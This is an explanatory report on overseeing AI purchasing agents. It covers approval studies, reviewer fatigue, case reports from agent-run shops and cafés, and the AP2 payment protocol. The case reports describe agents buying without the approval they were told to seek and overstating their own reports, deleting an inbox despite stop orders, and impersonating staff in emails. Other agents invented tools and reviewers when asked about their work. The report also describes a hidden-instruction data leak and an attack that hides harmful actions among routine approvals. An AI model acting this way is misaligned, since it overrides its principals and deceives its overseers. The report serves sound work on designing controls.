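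Tests are more dependable for comparisons, such as whether a policy card reduces unauthorised purchases or which of two models is easier to cheat. They are also good at finding a failure that should rule an agent out. If an agent makes a second payment in all nine trials, chance is an unlikely explanation. A company can better estimate its own error rate by giving the agent a few hundred of the company's past purchasing decisions, including some where the right answer was to buy nothing, and running each several times without letting the agent pay. Those records may contain too few repeated bills, final sales and pending approvals to reveal a weakness, so the company should add a few and score them separately from the ordinary orders.

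## Experiments and surveys on how people approve and delegate

When an agent fails a test or uses up its error budget, the usual remedy is to make it ask a person to approve every purchase. This helps only if the person notices the bad requests. Researchers have started to measure how often people notice them, mostly with coding agents, which ask for permission far more often than shopping agents do.

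### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were part of its job, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass nobody had requested.

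Yan compared three ways of giving permission. The first group decided whether to allow each action. In the second group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

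| | Approving each action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approved $12 travel insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Approved the $25 lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Let the assistant read private messages when asked | 35% | 43% | 74% |

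After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference wasn't reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Completion of the required actions stayed high in every group, at 94% with approval of each action and 97% with automated review. The rules reduced prompts by about 40% but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

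The rules did little because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were prompted about most of the overreach, and they approved two-thirds of those prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133 by hand, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked nothing the assistant needed, 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

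Yan's experiment can't show why people with rules approved more, because the groups differed in when they decided, how many prompts they saw and how broad each decision was. People who chose "never" for an action saw no prompts for it, which probably removed some likely refusals from the approval rates in the table. This doesn't explain the overall gap, though, because the 40% includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Also, 19 of the 35 people in the rules group joined after random assignment had ended. Among participants from the randomised phase, the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had set rules.

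Yan's definition of failure is also a problem, because it counts everything beyond the assigned task as overreach, even if the participant was glad of it. Of the people approving each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. An agent that asks before buying insurance and gets a yes hasn't gone further than its principal allowed. The experiment shows how readily people agree to extras, not how often they regret them, and nobody was spending their own money.

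Still, an "ask" rule doesn't reliably keep a household's agent from buying extras. About a third of the people who approved each action bought the lounge pass, as did 61% of those whose rule for spending was "ask". A "never" rule for optional extras would have prevented the purchase every time.

### Approval fatigue

Eighteen prompts in one short session are unlikely to wear anyone out. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models what might happen with many more. The model has a guard, which is software that either lets an agent's action through or sends it to a human reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a capacity of *C* reviews. After that, the chance of a correct review falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. After *n* reviews, with *n* above *C*, reliability is:

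max(0.2, 1 − 0.02(*n* − *C*))

Turan applied this to 125 coding actions, most of them dangerous or at least in need of approval. With a capacity of 25, the safest guard sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw every action. With a capacity of 50, the safest guard sent 72%, and 22% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw every action.

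This curve comes from a simulation with no human reviewers. More questions lead to less protection because Turan assumed that reviewers tire as they answer more of them, and the formula includes no breaks for recovery. The model shows that the best number of questions can be below the maximum, but a company can't use it to find that number.

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one harmful action among routine ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 routine actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 routine actions. A dishonest seller could try something similar by triggering harmless questions about delivery slots and substitutions before raising the price.

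Some measurements of real people can be compared with this model. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of its permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that people had stopped reading the prompts, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were harmless.

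The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before it started work. They may be rejecting plans as a matter of taste, but they evidently do object when asked about a whole piece of work. A buying agent might therefore get more careful answers by presenting one weekly basket than by sending thirty separate prompts.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers of code written by AI agents through 11,429 reviews over seven months. Reviewers approved 28% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42% in the latest tenth. Over the same span, they wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Approval of code written by humans fell during those months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

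Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, meaning that people look less closely at something they have seen many times. But they did not measure whether the agents' code was improving, and several agents received updates during the period. If the code improved, approving more of it with fewer comments would be sensible.

Many people eventually stop answering approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without making its effects clear. If a company responds to errors by requiring more approvals, people may therefore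 end up reviewing fewer actions.

### Planted errors

A company can test whether its approvers still check what they approve by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, but approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring.

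Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

The decline fits Turan's idea of fatigue, but in Turan's model a fresh reviewer catches everything, whereas these testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. If purchasing staff behaved the same way, asking them fewer questions would help less than the model implies. The decline is also less certain than it looks, because each tester saw only one planted command. The early and late figures therefore come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

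Anthropic sells the automated alternative, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic was more cautious in its earlier article, saying the automated reviewer shouldn't replace careful human review of critical systems. In that article's test, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. Software can also recognise a dangerous command more easily than an unneeded order, which can look exactly like a needed one.

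In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend routinely planting errors to check the people who oversee agents. If someone misses them, the employer can offer a break, a different task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that all of this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff performance. Reviewers might also learn to spot the planted errors and miss the real ones.

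For a buying agent, a planted error could be an order for a bearing that doesn't fit the pump, with the payment software set never to pay for it. Planted errors should resemble the agent's real mistakes, because a supervisor who catches an order for 9,000 bags of coffee may still not check part numbers. As with missed needs, it takes 29 catches in a row to show that fewer than 10% get past, or about seven months at one planted error a week. Pooling results from several supervisors is faster but can hide one who approves everything.

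### What the approver can see

Some bad approvals happen because the approval request leaves out what the approver needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that should send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead it to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks normal because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary.

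Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, in email, document and purchasing tasks. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
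| Those details, the original instruction and a log of every step | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The advantage of the last prompt over the full log could be due to chance. In real use, people might approve more bad requests than these volunteers did, because far fewer than half of the requests would be bad.

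The same approach would suit split and repeated purchases. Software can add any recent orders from the same seller to the prompt, so the approver doesn't have to rely on the agent's explanation.

Better prompts also made people slightly more likely to refuse legitimate requests, which can be expensive. The pump supervisor in the ordering example always answered correctly, so asking about each alarm was worth roughly $80 after paying for the supervisor's time. If the supervisor wrongly refused one needed bearing in ten, the cost of the stopped pumps would cancel that gain. The volunteers refused between 8% and 14% of legitimate requests. A supervisor who knows the pumps should do better, but a company can't assume that requiring approval is the safe option when failing to order a needed part costs far more than ordering an unneeded one.

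### What people say they would delegate

People describe themselves as more careful than these measurements suggest. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Anthropic tested different people, so the figures don't show that anyone was lying, but an employer who relied on such answers would probably overestimate how carefully people review requests.

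Surveys of shoppers ask how much they would let an agent do. The largest comes from the consulting firm Accenture, which questioned 25,590 consumers in 16 countries in January 2026. Wright, Oteh and colleagues (2026), in *Talk to my AI agent*, report three levels of delegation:

| What the agent would do | Share of consumers willing |
|---|---|
| Carry out specific instructions, such as reordering a product or returning shoes | 74% |
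| Choose what to buy within set limits, with the consumer approving before payment | 32% |
| Choose and buy within set limits, without approval | 9% |

Accenture's example of the last level is an agent that takes over grocery shopping with a budget of $200 a week, which is very close to "keep me stocked". Three-quarters of consumers would let an agent handle shopping tasks, but only about one in eleven would give it this kind of standing authority. Willingness was highest for recurring services such as insurance and utilities, at 12.5%, compared with 8.6% for groceries and other routine supplies, and about 7% to 8% for travel and for lifestyle goods such as clothes and electronics.

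Other surveys had similar results. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that some people would let an agent fill a shopping cart, but most of them would not let it pay. The few exceptions mainly involve routine or cheap purchases, or strict rules set in advance. Gartner (2026) found that 54% of US consumers who had used AI while shopping for a recent purchase had to double-check the AI.

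Accenture's survey covers people spending their own money, so its 9% figure is weak evidence about companies. Purchasing managers could find delegation less attractive because they spend an employer's money and answer to auditors, or more attractive because they may have hundreds of dull orders to place each week.

Even for consumers, stated willingness is weak evidence of what they will do, partly because the answers depend heavily on the wording. In the same Accenture survey, 74% said they would sooner rely on their own AI agent than on their best friend to buy something for them, which is hard to reconcile with the 9% who would let one buy without approval. Many respondents had also never tried the product they were asked about. Nearly a third said experimenting with cheap, low-risk purchases would make them more comfortable with autonomous agents.

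People also sometimes approve actions they ruled out minutes earlier. Before Yan's simulated day began, participants said which things an assistant should do automatically, ask about first or never do. In the group with standing rules, 56 of the overreach prompts were for actions the participant had put in the "never" category, and participants approved 24 of them. The study took about 11 minutes on average. Yan couldn't tell whether participants had reconsidered or just clicked.

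People seem to delegate more as they get used to an agent. New users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The users who stay are probably the ones who like the product, so the increase doesn't show that everyone would come to trust it.

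Default settings may matter more than opinion or experience. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. Users who say they prefer to approve each action now have to change a setting to do so. If shops make automatic purchasing the default, far more than 9% of customers could end up with it. Counting how many leave it on after receiving something they didn't need would measure their willingness better than any of these surveys.

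## Case reports of agents that bought, traded or acted wrongly

Some agents have spent real money or acted on real accounts, and a few companies, journalists and regulators have described in detail what went wrong. These reports can't give an error rate because nobody counted the purchases that went well. But they often show which control was missing, and sometimes that a control existed but wasn't connected to anything.

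### Claude's office shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and decided when to reorder. Its instructions were to make a profit and not to order much more than the storage would hold, about 30 of each product. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, restocked the shelves and, without the agent knowing, acted as the wholesaler.

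According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claudius was good at finding suppliers and reordered products when they ran low, but it was bad at nearly everything involving prices. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without researching them, bought many cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

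The orders met real customer demand for cubes. A limit on each order would have reduced the loss. A rule blocking any sale below cost would have prevented it, as would collecting payment before ordering, at a price that covered the cost.

Claudius also missed an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online. The agent only promised to keep the request in mind. Like other unmet needs, this one did not appear in the purchase records.

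Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who were about 99% of its customers. When one of them questioned this, it announced it would eliminate discount codes, then brought them back within days. An agent can go back on such a promise, but a quota on discount codes, enforced by the checkout software, would have applied regardless of what Claudius agreed to in conversation.

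For a time, the agent also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. The account number should have come from a fixed setting that the model couldn't change.

### A manager running on the same model

For the second phase, described in a second *Project Vend* report (December 2025), Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models and gave it better research tools. Its inventory system now always showed what each item had cost, and it could send payment links so that customers paid before it ordered. Anthropic also added two agents, one to make T-shirts and other merchandise and another, called Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and approve financial decisions.

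Anthropic reports these changes after the chief executive arrived:

| | Change |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

The first two rows make segregation of duties look more successful than it was, because refunds and credits gave up the whole price of an item, whereas a discount gave up only part of it. Seymour Cash, the shop's AI chief executive, refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to go easy on a customer but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

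A limit on discounts alone can therefore lead an agent to give money away through gifts, refunds or credits instead. The shop needed one cumulative cap on all four.

Claudius did better when a procedure required it to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic. The merchandise agent also did well, which Anthropic attributes partly to a clear division of work. Separating different jobs seems to have helped more than adding a second opinion from the same model.

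Weeks with losses became rare, though it's hard to say why. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, and employees were getting tired of pressing for discounts. Anthropic also sells Claude, so it has an interest in reporting progress, although it was frank about the failures. Claudius still had no way to pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase, and the improved results are weak evidence of how it would have done with authority to buy without approval.

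Almost any spending limit would have allowed one mistake from this phase. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price agreed in advance. Seymour Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260, and both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee then pointed out that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. A rule limiting the agent to goods for immediate delivery would have blocked the contract even if the agent didn't know the law.

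### Credits that no spending limit counted

Anthropic next gave reporters at The Wall Street Journal access to Claudius and invited them to attack it. They talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Since Anthropic had invited the attack, the result is more a warning about dishonest customers than a prediction of how ordinary ones would behave.

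By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven agent-run vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

In the most expensive example, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "happy hour" at which everything cost $1. It offered one customer $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer asked for a thousand of these, and the agent agreed to sell $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. Andon Labs puts the direct loss at $49,000. The agent eventually asked the company for advice and cancelled the happy-hour orders, so probably little of this money left the business.

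An ordinary spending cap would not have applied to the store credit, because the agent hadn't paid anybody. A store credit is a promise to hand over goods later, and a cap has to count such promises at their full value on the day the agent makes them. Similarly, a buying agent that signs a 12-month contract at $80 a month has committed $960, though only $80 appears on the first card statement.

The report also shows why an agent's own account is a poor record of its work. An Andon Labs employee asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it used Amazon. The agent described a tool that logged in to the company account, filled a cart and left the last button for a human to press. The tool did not exist, but when the employee said so, the agent insisted that it did, gave the tool's name and listed its inputs.

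Another agent, running on the small open model gpt-oss-20b, claimed that at least two members of a pricing team reviewed every price change. When asked who they were, it made up four names. An auditor who relied on the agent's answers would have wrongly recorded that the shop had segregation of duties. Checking a log written by the software that runs the tools would have settled both questions in seconds, because the log would have contained no calls to an Amazon tool and no reviews.

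Andon Labs uses other models to monitor its agents as they work. To save money, it gives each monitor only a short stretch of messages, which is often too little to determine whether an agent's statement is true. Human review caught at least one mistake. A customer pretending to have $1 million asked an agent to find new language-processing algorithms, and the agent drafted an email to MIT about licensing some. A person read the draft and stopped it from being sent.

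### Napkins for a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, in charge of nearly everything except making the coffee. Mona had to work out what the café would need and order it, which is close to a "keep me stocked" instruction.

Mona, an AI agent running a café in Sweden, ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits, according to AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026). In its first week it ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove, and it later ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes to replace the fresh ones in the sandwiches, according to the company's account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

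The agent also failed to buy things that were needed. On some days it ordered far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Counting only the surplus would have left out these shortages. An error budget for shortages would have been easy to run here, because the staff knew at once when there was no bread.

An Andon Labs employee told AP that the ordering problems were probably due to the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of that window, the agent can no longer consider it when deciding what to buy. Ordinary software can fix this by keeping a list of stock and open orders and showing it to the agent before each purchase.

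A limit based on days of use would have worked better than a spending limit, because napkins are cheap. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days. At that rate, and with two napkins per purchase, 6,000 napkins would last at least 300 days. A rule that holds any order of more than 60 days' supply for a person to review would have caught this one. The egg order needed a different check, against a list of what the café could cook.

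AP reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, though much of the money went on one-time set-up costs. According to Tuutti, running the model cost at least as much as the day's revenue on many days in November.

Mona also caused problems for people outside the experiment. When it made a mistake, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, argues that such experiments are unethical unless a person checks messages that affect outsiders. The agent also wrote to the alcohol licensing authority under an employee's name and, after being told to stop, did it again under a colleague's, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Software that doesn't let the agent change the sender's name would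 have prevented the second attempt. Cancelled orders should also count against the error budget, even when the supplier gives a full refund, because otherwise the agent's record leaves out the extra work it caused the supplier.

The company's shop in San Francisco had similar problems. Its agent, Luna, which runs on Claude, started with $100,000 and a company credit card. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna had placed large unnecessary orders within two weeks of the shop's opening. The title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) indicates that candles were among the surplus. By September Luna had $60,000 left. An SFGate reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp all of Luna's decisions, which means a person approved the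 candle order if that rule already applied in April.

Andon Labs has a commercial interest in these stories. In September 2026, it began offering outsiders a research preview of the platform its businesses run on, which gives agents access to email, banking and a browser. Funny failures bring it publicity, but it also needs customers to believe that agents can run a business.

### Operator and the $31 eggs

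In early 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that used its own web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Fowler logged it in to grocery delivery services, which had his credit card on file. The agent found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but that site had a $20 minimum order, so it moved on to Instacart. Fowler walked away from the computer, and a few minutes later his credit card's app notified him of a purchase.

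The eggs cost $13.19, and a $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees, a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee and a 25-cent bag brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68, according to The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). Fowler thinks the checkout page obscured some of the fees.

Operator overreached, because Fowler had asked it to find eggs, not buy them. The purchase also broke the rule in OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) that Operator "should ask for approval" before any significant action, such as submitting an order. OpenAI says it trained Operator to do this to keep the user in control, but the payment could go through without Fowler's approval. OpenAI told the Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and promised stricter confirmation requirements.

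A $50 spending limit would have let this purchase through. A payment step that the agent couldn't complete alone, like the face or fingerprint scan that ChatGPT Wallet now requires, would have stopped it. Logging out of the account with the saved card would also have worked, since the agent didn't need a card to compare prices. The card company's alert reached Fowler within minutes and was a more useful record than the agent's own report, which understated the cost by $11.75.

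The purchase was a breach of authority, so a single instance should have been enough to stop the agent, however small the sum. OpenAI said that Operator "occasionally" failed to ask for confirmation but gave no number. If Operator had made 200 purchases by then and skipped the question twice, the failure rate would be 1%. If it had made 200,000, the rate would be 0.001%, and the newspaper story would have been the same. News reports leave out purchases that go as expected, and they also miss errors that nobody checks for, such as an order that was $4 too expensive.

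Company trials could supply the count of good and bad deals that newspaper stories lack, and compare those deals under different conditions. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded goods on behalf of the company's employees and closed deals without asking them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, one of which was real, and gave everyone an agent based on the same model in only two of the four. However, the agents represented colleagues at the company that makes the model, and strangers may well bargain harder and cheat more.

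### An inbox deleted after an instruction to wait

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, Yue asked OpenClaw, an agent running on a home computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told to, but the agent started deleting emails without waiting.

Yue's messages telling the agent to stop had no effect. Screenshots described by Willison show messages at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm, the last in capitals, while the agent kept running commands to clear out everything old. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. Accounts of the damage differ. Yue spoke of the whole inbox, according to Goldman (2026) in Fortune, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a machine-written summary, says hundreds of emails were deleted.

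Yue blamed the size of the inbox. When a conversation outgrows the context window, some agents replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. In Yue's account, the instruction to wait was in the older part, and the summary left it out. This is plausible, but Yue wasn't sure it was the full explanation. Yue had earlier tried to delete every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files and wondered whether one had survived, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

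An instruction like "don't order anything until I say so" could be lost in the same way. A buying agent that reads hundreds of product pages will also fill its context window, and a spending limit written in the conversation can disappear. This is another reason to enforce limits outside the model.

The task only required reading the inbox, so the simplest control would have been to let the agent read emails but not delete them. If it did need to delete emails, a limit of 20 deletions an hour would have held the loss to about 20 while Yue ran to the computer. A stop button should also cut off the agent's access directly, because Yue's stop messages went to the same model that had already lost the first instruction.

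Before this, the agent had worked well for weeks on a small practice inbox, according to Goldman. That trial did not test for the failure, which depended on the inbox's size. A company that tries out a buying agent on a dozen products could make the same mistake, so the trial should include a purchase history as long as the real one.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In the most expensive case, which did not involve AI, the large US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because its software kept placing unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, described what happened in an October 2013 order against the company.

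Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In the days before the failure, Knight had installed new code on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed.

When trading opened, the signal switched Power Peg back on at the eighth server. The function was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares, but a change in 2005 had disconnected it from the running count and Knight hadn't retested it, so it kept ordering. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Mona's napkin orders had a similar cause, since that agent had also lost track of what it had already ordered.

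Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once the trouble began, engineers made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg there too.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but the limit wasn't linked to anything that could block an order. Knight unintentionally ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others. At the average rate, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second. Even an attentive employee couldn't have reacted that quickly, but a limit that blocked orders would have prevented nearly all of the loss.

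The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if it looks like an error or a duplicate. The SEC found that Knight's controls fell short and fined it $12 million, about as much as Knight had lost in a little over a minute.

Few buying agents could lose money nearly that fast, because shops take time to accept orders and ship goods. But a company that lets an agent place orders with hundreds of suppliers at once has the same weakness if its cap only produces a report. The ninety-seven emails did not help, and reporting a breached limit in a weekly summary would not help either. The cap, the duplicate check and the alarm all need to be able to stop the next order.

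## Payment protocols and what an audit trail can prove

Knight Capital's $2 million limit failed because nothing connected it to the software that placed the orders. A payment protocol can make that connection by having the shop and the payment companies check the principal's limits before money moves. It can also leave signed records for an auditor. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has detailed public rules for doing both when no human is present.

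AP2 uses digital signatures and hashes. A digital signature is a code computed from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key's holder signed that exact document. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if the document changes. One record can include the hash of another to link them.

### One unattended purchase

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample records for an agent buying limited-edition gold sneakers in a women's size 9. The user names one shop, sets a maximum of $200 and gives the agent an hour. The purchase then goes like this:

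1. The agent drafts two open mandates, which contain conditions instead of a finished order. The checkout mandate names the shoe and the shop. The payment mandate allows up to $200 to that shop, and includes a hash of the checkout mandate so that nobody can use it to pay for something else. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
2. An approval screen shows the user both mandates. It must run on ordinary software, with no language model involved. The user approves with a fingerprint or face scan, the software signs the mandates, and the user leaves.
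3. The agent finds the shoes for $199 and fills a basket. The shop signs a record of the basket and sends it to the agent.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates, one for this basket and one for a payment of exactly $199.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, such as the user's digital wallet, which checks them and releases a payment token for this purchase.
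6. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the shop, which checks them and asks its payment processor to collect the money.
7. The processor checks that the token belongs to this basket and takes the payment. The processor and the shop each sign a receipt.

| Who | What they check | What they can produce in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Credential provider | Signatures, amount and payee | Payment mandates and payment receipt |
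| Shop | That the basket is the one it signed, and that the mandate allows the items and the shop | Checkout mandates and checkout receipt |
| Payment processor | That the payment belongs to this basket | Payment mandates and payment receipt |

The card network may also check the payment mandates, and the agent's software keeps copies of everything. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary software to do all the checks, so a seller's persuasive product page can't influence the result. If the price rises to $205, the wallet won't release a token.

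The shop's check is less dependable, because the shop wants the sale. If the shop adds a pair of socks that the buyer didn't authorize, its own software is supposed to reject the order. The shop could skip this check, but the signed mandate would later show that it had accepted an order it should have refused.

A shop can also ask the user to confirm a purchase, for example when the request doesn't name a specific product. An agent told to "keep me stocked" may therefore have to go back to the user for confirmation more often than the user expects.

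### Who signs for the user

AP2 allows two ways to produce the signature in step 2. An outside issuer, such as the user's bank, can provide a digital credential that signs the mandates when the user approves. Alternatively, the company behind the agent can sign with its own key after asking the user on its own screen, so the signature doesn't have to come from a key that belongs to the user.

The second arrangement is simpler, but it produces weaker evidence in a dispute between the user and that company. If the user remembers approving $100 and the mandate allows $200, the company's signature proves only that the company recorded $200.

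One company may also play several or all of the roles. A large platform, for example, could provide the agent, the approval screen and the wallet. The signatures would still reveal tampering by outsiders, but the purchase would lose much of its segregation of duties. A business that plans to let an agent spend large sums should get at least the approval screen or the wallet from a different company.

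### Budgets and repeat orders

AP2 supports most of the limits a principal would want for a single purchase:

| Limit | What the principal can set | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per order | A maximum and a minimum | The number of orders |
| Total budget | A maximum for all payments under one mandate | Payments under other mandates |
| Frequency | On demand, or at intervals from daily to yearly | An urgent need between orders |
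| Number of orders | A maximum | The size of each order |
| Products and shops | Lists of acceptable ones | Which of them the agent picks |
| Dates | The earliest and latest payment date, and an expiry time | Whether the need is real |

Suppose a household authorises one coffee order a month, up to 12 times, for at most $40 each and $400 in total. The wallet has to keep the running total, because each shop has a record of only its own sales. If guests finish the coffee in two weeks, the agent must wait until the next month or ask the household for approval, so the frequency limit can leave the household without coffee.

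The total budget covers the mandate's whole life and doesn't reset. A factory that wants a $25,000 monthly cap, with any number of orders, would have to sign a new mandate each month. It would also need a separate control on total spending if several mandates were active at once.

The rules for repeat orders look unfinished. Payment mandates have a recurrence limit, but checkout mandates don't. An agent also can't present an open mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected, which seems to rule out repeat orders such as monthly coffee. The documentation's main examples are single purchases, such as shoes once they drop below $100 or two concert tickets for up to $1,000. At present, the protocol suits a single delayed purchase better than standing authority to restock a kitchen.

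The documentation defines the maximum per order in cents, but its example is 100.50. It gives no unit for the total budget, whose example is 1000.00. A budget of 1000 will stop the agent at $10 if the software reads it as cents, but at $1,000 if the software reads it as dollars. Before relying on each limit, a company should test it by trying to exceed it.

A signed mandate also keeps its limit until it expires, even if the principal has since decided on a lower one. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish the task. An hour is enough for the sneakers, but a year of coffee orders needs a long-lived mandate or regular renewals.

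AP2 has no standard condition for some important terms. The sample basket for the sneakers includes a 30-day return policy, but the user can't require one with the standard conditions. Companies may add their own conditions, but software must treat any condition it doesn't recognise as failed, so a "refundable only" rule would block purchases at every shop that hadn't adopted it. That is inconvenient but probably worth it for expensive goods, since the models in the clothing and hotel experiments far too often bought things they couldn't return.

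### What a hijacked agent could still do

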